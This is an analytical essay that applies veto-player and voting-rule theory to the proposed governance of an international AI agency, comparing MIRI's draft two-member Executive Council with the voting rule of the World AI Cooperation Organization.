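# Veto players in an international AI agency: participation by powerful states and the ability to change rules

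## What an AI agency would decide and who could block it

A veto player is an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo, meaning the rule currently in force, can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory of political institutions on this concept, covering parliaments, presidencies, courts and the European Union. In an international organisation, the veto players are usually member states, and the founding treaty determines which ones.

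Governments would create an international AI agency by treaty to make or supervise rules for AI development. The states with the largest AI industries have the most to lose from an unfavorable decision, and they can refuse to join. They may join only if they can block decisions. But each state with that right would also have to consent to any later change in the rules, and the agency would have to revise its rules often because AI changes within months.

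### The decisions

The most detailed design for such an agency comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that believes superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to halt work towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many governments would want a milder agreement, but an agency with regulatory powers would still have to make much the same kinds of decision.

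The agency would limit training, the computation that produces a model. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It prohibits training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and leaves anything smaller unrestricted. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds a tighter cap of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model.

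The agency would also carry out inspections. States would have to move any cluster of more than 16 top-grade AI chips (hardware worth roughly $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities, and a state that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection at short notice. Separately, someone would have to approve training runs in the middle band, sales of advanced chips, and exemptions for narrow safety or medical work. Someone would also have to update the definitions, including the thresholds, the unit for counting chips and the list of restricted research.

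The passage of time weakens the treaty's definitions most. A FLOP threshold is a stand-in for the point at which a model becomes dangerous, which nobody can measure directly, and the relation between the two keeps shifting. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data rapidly increase what a given amount of computation can achieve, so a training run at the legal limit would yield a stronger model when the treaty took effect than it did when they wrote. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability halved every year. After three years, the draft's interval between review conferences, a run at the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what had once taken 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The permitted run would then surpass DeepSeek-R1 (trained with an estimated 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>) and gpt-oss-120b (an estimated 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>), two models that Scher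 and colleagues placed near the frontier in 2025 and that the original limit ruled out.

States would have reasons to loosen the rules as well as to tighten them, and would probably disagree about which to do. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that they chose a low threshold out of caution even though this means forgoing useful systems. They also intend the halt to last only until developers can build superintelligence safely.

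### Ideal points and voting rules

In a simple example, the status quo is a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and two states must both agree to change it. Each state has an ideal point, the limit it likes best, and prefers limits closer to it, measured in powers of ten. If one state's ideal is 10<sup>23</sup> and the other's is 10<sup>25</sup>, every lower limit is worse for the second state and every higher limit is worse for the first, so the limit stays at 10<sup>24</sup> although neither state likes it. Better algorithms might then lower the first state's ideal to 10<sup>22</sup> and the second's to 10<sup>23</sup>. Both would gain from a cut to 10<sup>23</sup> and would only have to bargain over whether to go lower. A veto therefore freezes a rule only when its holder prefers that rule to the available alternatives.

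Which states can block a decision depends on the voting rule. Unanimity means that every member must vote in favour. Consensus is a little weaker, because a decision passes unless a member who is present formally objects. A state can therefore let through something it dislikes by staying silent or absent. Under either rule any single member can block a decision, though under consensus it must attend and object openly. A qualified majority is a fixed share larger than half, commonly two-thirds, and some organisations weight the votes by population or money. Where each member has one vote and there are more than a few members, no state can block a decision alone, but a large enough group can.

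### The cost of losing a vote and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the trade-off behind these rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing a voting rule for a group of *n* members before knowing what the group would have to decide, and asked how many members, *k*, should have to agree. Two costs depend on the answer. External costs are the losses that the person expects from decisions which others take against his or her interest. They fall as *k* rises and reach zero when *k* equals *n*, since nobody can then outvote anybody. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with *k*, and steeply near unanimity, where each remaining member knows that its consent is indispensable and can hold out for a better price. The best rule is the *k* that makes the sum smallest:

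*C*(*k*) = *E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*)

where *E* stands for the external and *D* for the decision-making costs.

Rules become harder to change as more states gain a veto. If each state had an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposed revision, two states would both accept it 81 per cent of the time, while 29 states would all accept it about 5 per cent of the time. This calculation is crude because real states bargain and their views tend to move together, so large bodies do better than it suggests. Even so, a unanimity requirement that works for two governments may prevent thirty from revising the rules.

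The best *k* also depends on the kind of decision. The rule should move towards unanimity where a lost vote would be ruinous, because external costs then dominate, but a simple majority will do where little is at stake. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which describes itself as a rough research note, lists an organisation's scope and its voting rule as separate design options. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning implies that the scope should largely determine the voting rule. States might accept majority voting on a training programme for officials and insist on a veto over limits on their own companies. Founding treaties loosely fit this reasoning. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that they contain more veto rights and exit clauses where the founders' power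 is more unequal.

Requiring unanimity reduces external costs to zero only if the harm comes from new decisions. A veto lets a state block a change it does not want, but does not help a state harmed by a rule already in force. If a training limit has become too loose, a state that wants it tightened remains exposed to the risk from other states' training runs for as long as one of them refuses. Unanimity therefore suits states that can accept the existing rules, but AI changes so quickly that it is hard to know in advance which states those will be.

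### A council of two

MIRI's draft gives decision-making power to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council acts by "unanimous consensus" to approve challenge inspections, set budgets and policies, and appoint the head of the technical body that does the daily work. That body may update most definitions unless the Council vetoes the change. More fundamental changes are amendments, which also need consensus in the Council. The United States and China are therefore the two veto players at the start. Every other state that joins is bound by the rules and has no formal power to block changes to them.

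Scher and colleagues defend starting with only two states on the Council. They argue that an agreement is most flexible when few parties must consent to changes, and that any AI agreement needs these two states to participate. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, the design protects the two strongest states from external costs, meaning the harm from decisions they oppose, and limits bargaining to one pair, but leaves all other states exposed to those costs. Scher and colleagues expect other states to join anyway, either for security and access to AI infrastructure or because of sanctions. They also allow the Council to grow, and anticipate that it may add states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. Some smaller countries have such leverage because they are home to firms that make advanced chips or chip-making machines. If the Council still decides by consensus, each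 new member gains a veto, so making the Council more representative reduces the flexibility that justified keeping it small.

The rule also affects enforcement. If inspections need the consent of both Council members, either can refuse an inspection of its own facilities. The Council may also arbitrate disputes and confirm violations, and if it does so by consensus, a finding against the United States or China would require the accused state's agreement. The draft provides workarounds only outside the Council. Both governments keep their own intelligence efforts, states may respond to a violator with measures ranging from trade restrictions to, in the extreme, military action, and a dissatisfied party may withdraw on 12 months' notice.

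All of this is a proposal from a research institute. No government has signed it, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### A treaty with a fallback

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is further along. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records, and eight more followed within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37, including China, Russia, Brazil, Lesotho and Dominica, but no European Union state. The United States is not a member. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted by 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, written for the news agency Xinhua. China's legislature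 voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports, which made China the first state to do so. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications.

WAICO's mandate is mainly cooperative. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, lists its functions as matching supply and demand for AI among members, building capacity, encouraging open-source work, aligning strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and cooperating with the United Nations and other organisations. It covers only civilian AI. The list includes nothing like a limit on training, a licence or an inspection. (An article featured on Völkerrechtsblog proposes a different, stronger treaty body of the same name, with authority to monitor compliance with safety standards.) Magliveras does raise the possibility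 that WAICO will one day produce binding norms, which would make its voting rule much more important than it is now.

On his account, Article 7 of the agreement contains that rule. A Council of all members makes decisions in plenary sessions, which at least two-thirds of the members must attend. The Council first seeks consensus. If it cannot reach one "after every effort has been exhausted", it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

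Because the quorum and the majority are both two-thirds, a decision can pass with relatively few votes. With 29 members the quorum is 20, and two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 14 votes are enough if everyone present votes. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but 13 out of 20 is only 65 per cent. He also warns that an organisation of three members could decide with one vote in favour, but its quorum would be two, and both would have to agree because two-thirds of two is more than one. Both of his figures are possible if one member of the quorum abstains and the Council follows the United Nations General Assembly, which does not count abstainers as "present and voting". In that case 13 votes out of 19 are enough, as is one out of one.

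| Members | Quorum | Votes in favour needed at quorum | Votes against that block at quorum | Votes against that block at full attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 13 |

*Every member present is assumed to vote. The relevant membership is the number of states that have ratified.*

With 29 or 38 members, fewer than half the membership can therefore bind the rest, and no state is a veto player on its own. A lone objector can delay a decision while members seek consensus. The length of the delay depends on who may declare that every effort to reach consensus has failed. Magliveras finds no details in the agreement about the powers of the Council's chairperson and presumes the rules of procedure will supply them.

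The same arithmetic applies to China, which proposed the organisation and hosts it but has no formal power to block its decisions. This may be because the stakes are small. Losing a vote on a capacity-building project does a large state little harm, so Buchanan and Tullock would predict a lenient rule. China may also expect to get its way without a veto because it initiated the organisation and hosts it. An agency that could limit training would be a harder test of whether powerful states would accept having no veto. If the United States joined WAICO as its 39th member, it would need 13 allies to block a decision at a fully attended meeting, but it could block one alone in MIRI's Council.

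## How the number and distance of veto players limit change

MIRI's Council of two would have fewer veto players than a body of 38 states deciding by consensus, but it would not necessarily revise its rules more easily. Two governments that want opposite things can block each other for decades, while 38 that want nearly the same thing may agree quickly. George Tsebelis's theory therefore considers both the number of veto players and the distance between them. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) compares countries with very different institutions by asking whose agreement a policy change requires. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) groups the United States with Italy because both have many veto players, and Britain with Greece because each has one. It also applies the theory to the European Union, which fits none of the usual categories. An international agency does not fit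 them either, but applying the theory requires only a list of the actors who must agree and an estimate of what each of them wants.

### The winset and the unanimity core

Suppose that an AI agency can set a rule anywhere on a scale of strictness from 0, which leaves developers free, to 10, which bans nearly everything. If *q* is the status quo and *x*<sub>i</sub> is the ideal point of player *i*, that player prefers a new rule *p* when it lies closer to the ideal point:

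|*p* − *x*<sub>i</sub>| < |*q* − *x*<sub>i</sub>|

The rules that meet this condition lie between *q* and 2*x*<sub>i</sub> − *q*, the mirror image of the status quo across the ideal point. The winset, *W*(*q*), contains the rules that meet the condition for every veto player. The unanimity core is the set of status quos with an empty winset, so a rule in the core stays in force as long as every veto player must agree to a change. On a single scale, the core runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest, because moving a rule in that range in either direction takes it further from the ideal point of the player at one end.

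If a lenient state has its ideal point at 2 and a strict state has its ideal point at 8, the core runs from 2 to 8 and has a length of 6. A rule of 5 stays in place because the strict state refuses to loosen it and the lenient state refuses to tighten it. A rule of 10 can be replaced by anything between 6 and 10. The lenient state prefers anything below 10, but the strict state prefers only rules between 6 and 10, because 6 is as far from 8 as 10 is. If the lenient state moves to 4 and the strict state to 6, the core shrinks to a length of 2, and they can agree to replace a rule of 10 with anything between 2 and 10.

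| Status quo | Winset with states at 2 and 8 | Winset with states at 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 |
| 3 | empty | 3 to 5 |
| 5 | empty | empty |
| 7 | empty | 5 to 7 |
| 10 | 6 to 10 | 2 to 10 |

*Each range excludes its end points, which at least one state likes no better than the status quo.*

If the states at 2 and 8 replace the rule of 10 with anything from 6 to 8, the new rule lies inside the core and neither state can get it changed again.

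Tsebelis measures policy stability by the size of the winset, the set of rules that could replace the present one. A large winset is more likely to include some rules that meet an outside requirement, such as being easy for inspectors to check. A small winset allows only small changes, which may not be worth the effort of negotiating them. For instance, with one state at 2, a strict state at 8, and a status quo of 8.5, the winset runs from 7.5 to 8.5, and the strict state can gain at most half a point.

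A large winset makes change possible, but the veto players may still leave the rule alone. In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (2025), Tsebelis predicts that rigid constitutions will all have few amendments, while flexible ones will vary from few to many. By the same reasoning, an agency with two like-minded veto players could still leave an obsolete limit in place.

### Number, distance and cohesion

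Tsebelis's proposition about number is that the winset "does not increase" when more players must agree. The proof is short. Any rule that *n* + 1 players all prefer to the status quo is also one that the original *n* players prefer, so the new winset lies inside the old one:

*W*<sub>n+1</sub>(*q*) ⊆ *W*<sub>n</sub>(*q*)

The slogan "more veto players, more stability" is true only in a weak sense, because an added player never makes change easier but may leave it as hard as before. If a state at 9 joins the states at 2 and 8, the core lengthens from 6 to 7 and the winset of a rule at 10 shrinks from 6–10 to 8–10. If the new state's ideal point is instead at 5, the core and the winset stay the same, which Tsebelis calls absorption.

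Distance between veto players limits change in a similar way. If the lenient state stays at 2 and the other state moves from 5 to 8, the core grows from 3 to 6, and the winset of a rule of 10 shrinks from the whole scale to the range between 6 and 10. Tsebelis proves that moving one player further from another along the same line never enlarges the winset, but it can also leave it unchanged. If the lenient state then moves from 2 to 0, the core lengthens, but the winset of 10 stays the same because the strict state already sets its limit. States with close ideal points may still agree only on small changes. States at 8 and 9 have a core only one point long, but both are nearly satisfied with a rule of 10, so they would agree only on something between 8 and 10.

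The distance between veto players can matter more than their number. Ten states spread between 4 and 6 have a core of length 2, a third as long as the core of two states at 2 and 8. This is one reason large bodies can agree more often than the 5 per cent calculated earlier for 29 states with independent opinions. It also qualifies the case for keeping MIRI's Council small. If the United States and China are the two states furthest apart on AI, a Council of those two would have a core as long as that of a council of every state.

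Tsebelis's third variable, internal cohesion, matters when a veto player is itself a group, such as a parliament. On a single scale, a group that decides by simple majority behaves like its median member. When it decides several issues together, different majorities can form, and some will accept changes that a person at the group's centre would refuse. Tsebelis measures cohesion with the yolk, which is defined using median lines. A median line has at least half the members on each side, counting those on the line itself, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every such line. If the yolk has radius *r* and its centre lies at distance *d* from the status quo, every change the group could accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. A single person has a yolk of radius zero. A group with a larger yolk may accept a wider range of changes, so internal division tends to make policy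 less stable.

The effect reverses when the group needs more than a simple majority. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, concludes that such a group can change more when its members are closer together. An example from *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* shows why. Seven legislators stand at the points 1 to 7. If an amendment needs five votes, the core runs from 3 to 5, and if it needs six, from 2 to 6. Spreading the legislators out lengthens both cores. WAICO's two-thirds rule has the same effect. With all 38 members present and voting, 13 can block, so if the members are lined up from the most lenient to the strictest, the core runs from the thirteenth to the twenty-sixth. The Council can therefore be unable to change a rule even though no single state is a veto player.

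Tsebelis then supposes that the legislators change their minds. Five of the seven move to the right, three of them past every position held before. The five-vote rule still permits only a small amendment, because the third legislator has moved only a little, and the six-vote rule permits none, because the second has not moved. Similarly, growing alarm about AI among most governments would not be enough to tighten a rule if the few others whose votes were needed were not alarmed.

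### Stability and failure

Policy stability can be welcome. The states at 2 and 8 cannot tighten a rule of 5, but they also cannot weaken a rule of 7. If the lenient state decided alone, it would cut that rule to 2. Tsebelis declines to judge whether stability is good in general, because whether people want it depends on whether they like the status quo. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, he calls this a tautology and is surprised at how often people ignore it.

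Tsebelis expects governments with several veto players to keep whatever deficit they are used to, which means a high one in Italy and a low one in Switzerland. Many economists argued instead that such governments run larger deficits, because each player demands its share of spending. Policy stability helps a government make credible promises, because investors need not fear that it will soon rewrite the rules. A state that had given up a large computing cluster under an AI treaty would value the same assurance.

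A blocked revision is therefore a failure only if the rule was bad from the start or has become bad. Tsebelis raises the second possibility when he writes that the ability to decide is useful if an outside shock disturbs a desirable process. Better algorithms are such a shock to a limit set in FLOP.

### Ganghof's objections

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, the political scientist Steffen Ganghof (2003) regards it as common sense that actors with a veto use it to further their interests. He asks whether the research built on Tsebelis's theory has established anything more. He doubts that scholars can identify the veto players, measure their preferences or treat different kinds of player as equivalent.

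When identifying veto players, a scholar can choose the list to fit the result. Ganghof gives the example of a British pension reform in which the government made large concessions, although it was powerful enough to pass its original plan. The political scientist Giuliano Bonoli explained the concessions by treating parts of the British executive as separate veto players. Ganghof replies that the government may instead have learned that its plan would cost more money or lose more votes than it had thought.

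Tsebelis had already offered a safeguard, a procedure for counting veto players before the outcome is known. Scholars list the institutions whose consent the constitution requires, replace an institution with the parties that control it if those parties form a stable majority, and remove any player whose veto adds no constraint beyond those of the others. For an international agency, the list of institutions is easy to draw up because the voting article of the founding treaty names the states that must agree. But a government that votes for an amendment may be unable to secure its own country's consent. *Veto Power* (Slapin 2011) recounts how EU members agreed on a constitution that French and Dutch voters rejected in referendums in 2005. If amendments to an AI treaty needed domestic ratification, parliaments and voters would also belong on the list.

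Measuring veto players' preferences is the harder problem. Ganghof separates the outcomes governments want from the policies they favour, which also depend on their beliefs about how policies work. A shock can change those beliefs. After the United States cut its income tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found smaller cuts in countries with more than one veto player, which seemed to confirm that veto players limit change. Yet the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand, which did not in principle favour tax cuts for the rich, cut rates about as much as Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives did in Britain. Ganghof infers that ministers everywhere had come to believe that high rates no longer worked. If so, the veto players within each country had probably come to favour similar policies too, and their number should have stopped mattering.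 Australia made its cuts even though its Senate was an additional veto player.

AI policy could shift in the same way. The lenient and the strict state may both want to avoid a catastrophe and disagree only about which limit would prevent one. A serious accident could then move the lenient state from 2 to 7. The core would shrink from 2–8 to 7–8, and a rule of 3, previously impossible to change, would become easy to tighten. A forecast based on the two states' positions before the accident would have wrongly predicted deadlock.

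Ganghof also doubts Tsebelis's main test, a study of labour laws in Western Europe. In that study, the most ideologically diverse government passed on average about one significant law fewer than a single-party government. Ganghof notes that this result depends on four exceptional governments, three of which held office for a very long time and so had more time to pass laws. He adds that Tsebelis placed parties on a general left–right scale, which is a poor guide to their views on a particular labour law. If the test had failed, scholars would probably have blamed the scale and kept the theory. Ganghof concludes that Tsebelis has built a coherent framework for making hypotheses, but that it can be tested only with added assumptions about what the players want.

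Later studies answer part of this criticism. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, collected about 5,600 reform measures in social, labour, economic and tax policy from 13 countries. They found no support for the theory when they treated all types of government alike. But among cabinets that had a majority only with every governing party's votes, they found fewer reforms the further apart the most extreme parties stood. *Constraining Ministerial Power*, which covers unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 rich countries between 1973 and 2000, also finds that veto players limit how far ministers can pursue their parties' aims. These results suggest that the theory works best where it is clear whose consent is needed. A council that decides by consensus meets that condition better than most governments, although all this evidence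 comes from parties in national governments.

Tsebelis has partly conceded the point about measurement. In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, he uses only voting rules to build an index of how hard constitutions are to amend, because preferences depend on the subject of each amendment and he cannot assess them in advance. The index is easy to apply, but it leaves out the distance between veto players, which in his theory can matter more than their number.

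Ganghof questions equivalence because two players with the same ideal point may use their vetoes differently. Tsebelis assumes that a player accepts any gain larger than the cost of making the change. But an opposition party may refuse a small improvement because voters will credit the government with it. Ganghof expresses a player's willingness to accept change as a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that the player will accept, divided by the distance between its ideal point and the status quo. Tsebelis's players all have a ratio of 1. A player that wants to deny its rival a success has a lower ratio, and a junior partner that values being in the coalition may have a higher one.

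Even a moderate reduction can produce deadlock. If the states at 2 and 8 both have a ratio of 0.6 and the current rule is 10, the lenient state, which is 8 points from the status quo, accepts nothing above 6.8, and the strict state, which is 2 points away, accepts nothing below 6.8. The range they could agree on shrinks from 6–10 to a single point, and with any lower ratio the rule of 10 stays in force although both dislike it. Governments that regard AI as a race might well have low ratios, since each would discount an improvement that also helped its rival.

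A veto held by a small country like Lesotho may also be worth less than one held by a large country like China. Slapin tested this on the negotiations for the European Union's Treaty of Amsterdam in the 1990s, in which every member had to consent. Preferring the status quo explained a country's success better than its size did, and the small Nordic countries got their way most often. He found a similar pattern in later treaty negotiations. The finding supports Tsebelis's practice of counting vetoes equally, but Slapin attributes it to the fact that nobody could credibly threaten to leave the Union or to expel a member, which might not be true of an AI agency.

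### When the veto players are states

Unlike a party in parliament, which stays bound by the country's laws if it loses, a state can leave an organisation, and the others can sometimes exclude it. Slapin models the effect. In a simple example, the status quo is 0, and a strict state whose ideal rule is 8 makes a final offer to a lenient state whose ideal is 2. If the lenient state has a secure veto, the strict state offers 4, the strictest rule the lenient state will accept. But the strict state may be able to demand that the lenient state accept 8 or leave. If leaving would be as bad for the lenient state as a rule 7 points from its ideal, it accepts 8, which is 6 points from its ideal, although the status quo was only 2 points away. If leaving would be only as bad as a rule 4 points from its ideal, it would rather leave than accept 8. The strict state then settles for 4, provided that losing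 the other state would be worse for it than giving up 4 points.

A formal veto can thus give a state less power than it appears to, and a state without one can still have great power. The United States might lose little by leaving an AI agency, while its departure would greatly harm the other members. If so, it could obtain concessions under almost any voting rule. A smaller state with a seat and a veto on MIRI's Council would have less bargaining power if the others could manage without it, though they could hardly exclude a country that makes indispensable chip machinery.

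States can also pay one another to accept a change, either in money or in concessions on other issues. Tsebelis leaves such payments out because almost any outcome becomes acceptable to someone who receives enough in return. Payments can change a rule that lies inside the core, but only if the states care about it to different degrees. Tightening a rule from 5 to 7 takes it 2 points towards the strict state and 2 points away from the lenient one. If both value a point equally, the strict state gains only as much as the lenient one loses, so no payment can leave both better off. If the strict state values each point twice as much, it gains 4 and the lenient state loses 2, so a payment of 3 leaves both better off. However, payments give every veto holder a reason to demand one. Thatcher threatened to block European Community business until Britain received a budget rebate, and eventually won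 back two-thirds of the disputed amount.

Finally, a state can agree to a rule and then ignore it. Tsebelis notes in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* that the concept of the core applies when someone can enforce agreements. Suppose the lenient state plans to act as if the limit were 3 whatever the text says. It then loses little by accepting a written limit of 7, so the rule becomes easier to change on paper while that state's developers carry on as before. A strict state that foresees this will want inspections along with the new text, and in MIRI's Council the lenient state would have to consent to those too.

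## When another veto holder makes no difference

Each state that joined MIRI's Council would gain a veto, but the rules would not necessarily become harder to change. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, every change that was possible before remains possible if the newcomer's ideal point lies inside the existing members' unanimity core.

### The rule and its proof

The proof assumes that every state judges a rule by its straight-line distance from the state's ideal point. On the 0–10 scale of strictness, the midpoint between a status quo of 10 and a proposal of 7 is 8.5, so every state with an ideal point below 8.5 is closer to the proposal and prefers it. That includes the states at 2 and 8 and every state between them.

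With two issues, ideal points lie on a plane. Connect the status quo *q* to the proposal *p*, and draw a line at right angles through the midpoint. Everyone on *p*'s side of this dividing line is closer to *p*. In symbols, a state with ideal point *x* prefers *p* when |*p* − *x*|² < |*q* − *x*|², which simplifies to

2*x* · (*p* − *q*) > |*p*|² − |*q*|²

where the dot means multiplying the coordinates issue by issue and adding the results. The squares of *x* cancel, so the condition is linear. If all the existing veto players meet it, any weighted average of their ideal points meets it too, and the core consists of exactly these averages: the segment between two ideal points, or the triangle with three ideal points as its corners. A newcomer inside the core therefore accepts everything that the others all accept. Tsebelis credits the dividing-line proof to Macartan Humphreys.

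A newcomer outside the core will block some changes that the others want, but only from certain starting points.

| Status quo | Winset with states at 2 and 8 | With a third state at 5 | With a third state at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
| 8.5 | 7.5 to 8.5 | 7.5 to 8.5 | empty |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |

The state at 5 never makes a difference. The state at 9 halves the winset of a rule of 10 and blocks any change to a rule of 8.5, which the others would have loosened a little. It has no effect on the winset of a rule of 1, because it would accept any tightening that the others accept.

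When all the veto players want to move a rule in the same direction, only the one closest to the status quo limits the change. If the status quo is 10, even the state at 2 would block nothing that the state at 8 would not already block. This fits Slapin's finding that being close to the status quo helped states succeed in the Amsterdam negotiations. Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom wanted a less ambitious treaty than Belgium, Italy and Spain, whose vetoes would therefore seldom have been the ones that limited it.

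### From parties to states

The rule began as a way of counting parties and parliamentary chambers. In his 1995 article, Tsebelis applied it only to institutions with identical political compositions. In Italy and Belgium, for example, the upper chamber had become a duplicate of the lower one, so he counted each parliament as a single veto player. By 2000, he had extended the rule to any player inside the core of the others.

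One of his examples is the French president, who must sign government ordinances but cannot veto laws. A president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority adds no constraint. When President François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to pass the same measures as laws. An agency can get around a veto in this way only if its treaty provides an alternative procedure.

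In these cases, party membership gives observers a good idea of where a president or a chamber stands, but Merkel (2003), in *Institutions and Reform Policy*, found it an imperfect guide when he studied Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens. Under the absorption rule, the Bundesrat, which represents the governments of the German states, does not count as a separate veto player when the governing parties control both chambers. But state leaders do not always follow their party leaders. From February 1999 to April 2002, neither the federal government nor the opposition could rely on a majority in the Bundesrat, because at least 18 of its 69 votes belonged to state coalitions that fitted neither side.

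Countries in an international agency do not even have a common party to suggest where they stand. Their vetoes also last longer. An election can turn a French president from an absorbed player into a constraint, and a later election can reverse this, but a state usually keeps a treaty veto until it agrees to give it up. Suppose the states at 2 and 8 admit a state at 7, whose veto at first blocks no change that they would both accept. If they later move to 4 and 6, they will both want to loosen a rule set at 7, but the new member will refuse because 7 is its ideal.

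*The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS* (Tsebelis, 2005), a study of the European Union's voting rules, repeats that some added veto players have no impact. Tsebelis could not tell which new members these would be because nobody yet knew their preferences, so he counted the combinations of governments that had enough votes to pass a decision. Under the Treaty of Nice, these made up about 8 per cent of all possible combinations in a Union of 15 members and 3.6 per cent in a Union of 25.

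Tsebelis acknowledged that this method is weak because a few winning combinations may form very often if their members want nearly the same thing. The method also cannot detect absorption. Under unanimity, only the combination of all members wins, so adding a third veto holder to a council of two would cut the share of combinations that win from one in four to one in eight, whatever the new member wanted.

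### The odds of absorption

If a newcomer's position is unknown, one can at least ask how often chance would place it inside the core. Let the ideal points be independent random draws from the same distribution on a line. Each of three states is equally likely to be the middle one, so the third falls between the first two only one time in three. When *n* states already have vetoes, the next one falls outside the core only if it is the lowest or the highest of all *n* + 1, which has a probability of 2/(*n* + 1). The probability of absorption is therefore

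(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

The chance that another veto holder makes no difference is 82 per cent for a council of ten and 95 per cent for a body of 38, the size of WAICO. So the first few members added to a small council are the most likely to make its rules harder to change.

The chance that a new veto holder makes no difference also depends on how far apart the existing members are. With vetoes at 2 and 8, a newcomer equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale has a 60 per cent chance of landing between them. With vetoes at 4 and 6, the chance is only 20 per cent. A third veto is therefore more likely to add a constraint when the first two states largely agree, which is also when they have the most flexibility to change the rules.

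A second issue makes exact absorption much rarer. Two players on a plane span only a line segment, which has no area, so the probability that a random third point falls on it is zero. Three players span a triangle, but if all four points are drawn uniformly at random from a square, the chance that the fourth lands inside the triangle is 11/144, or about 8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for four points on a line.

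However, a veto holder just off the segment between the others may make very little difference. Suppose a second scale from 0 to 10 measures how intrusive inspections are, and the states at 2 and 8 on strictness both want 5 on inspections. The status quo is 10 on strictness and 5 on inspections. A third state that wants 5 on strictness and 6 on inspections lies one point off the segment, and its veto removes less than 0.5 per cent of the winset's area. The core grows from a segment to a thin triangle that covers 3 per cent of all possible rules. If the third state instead wants 10 on inspections, its veto removes about 15 per cent of the winset, and the core covers 15 per cent of all possible rules.

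### A third veto for Russia, the European Union, the United Kingdom or India

Suppose the United States and China already have vetoes and the only issue is the training limit. Giving a veto to Russia, the European Union, the United Kingdom or India would then add no constraint if the new veto holder's preferred limit lay between the American and Chinese ones. A new veto holder that wanted a looser limit than both could stop them from tightening some loose limits, and one that wanted a stricter limit than both could stop them from loosening some strict limits.

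With more issues, a new member's veto is most certain to be redundant if that member wants exactly what an existing member wants on every issue, as in Tsebelis's original version of the rule. This would be true of Russia if it matched China, or of the United Kingdom if it matched the United States. Agreement on only some issues does not guarantee this. If the United Kingdom shared the American view on training limits but wanted more intrusive inspections than either existing member, it could block a reduction in inspections that both of them favoured.

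India might instead take a position between the two. It would add no constraint only if it compromised in the same proportion on every issue. For example, if it stood halfway between them on training limits, it would also have to stand halfway on inspections. If it stood halfway on limits but sided with China on inspections, it would lie off the segment, though perhaps not far off.

The European Union is harder to place because it is a group of governments. If every member government had to approve how the Union voted on the Council, the Union would add no constraint only if all their ideal points lay in the core. A single government stricter than both Washington and Beijing would have the same effect as the state at 9. If the Union decided its vote by qualified majority, one such government could not block a change alone. Finding out which of these conditions hold would require measuring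 the governments' positions.

### Why an absorbed state may still cause delay

An absorbed state gains from every change that the others all want, but it may still vote against such a change. Decisions can therefore slow as membership grows, even if no new member lengthens the core.

The state may have different priorities. As Ganghof points out, Tsebelis assumes that every player gives every issue the same weight. Suppose the state wants 5 on both strictness and inspections, exactly between the two existing members. The members propose to replace the rule of 10 on strictness and 5 on inspections with one of 8 and 6.5. If the state weights both issues equally, it gains, because its distance from the rule falls from 5 to about 3.4. But if a point on inspections matters three times as much to it as a point on strictness, its weighted distance rises from 5 to 5.4, and it vetoes the change.

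The others may also be unsure where the state stands. If they think its ideal point on strictness could be either 5 or 9, they do not know whether it would accept a cut from 10 to 7. A state at 5 would, but a state at 9 would accept nothing below 8. The others can propose 7 and risk a refusal, or propose a smaller cut that the state would accept in either case.

Agreement on broad aims does not remove this uncertainty. Ganghof gives the example of German tax policy, where parties and constitutional judges both support the principle of taxing different kinds of income equally. The parties also have to consider budgets and elections, so they nearly always favour unequal treatment, while the judges may insist on equality. Parties that choose judges for their general outlook can therefore create a veto player outside their own core. A council could make the same mistake if it admitted a state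 because that state shared the broad aim of preventing an AI catastrophe.

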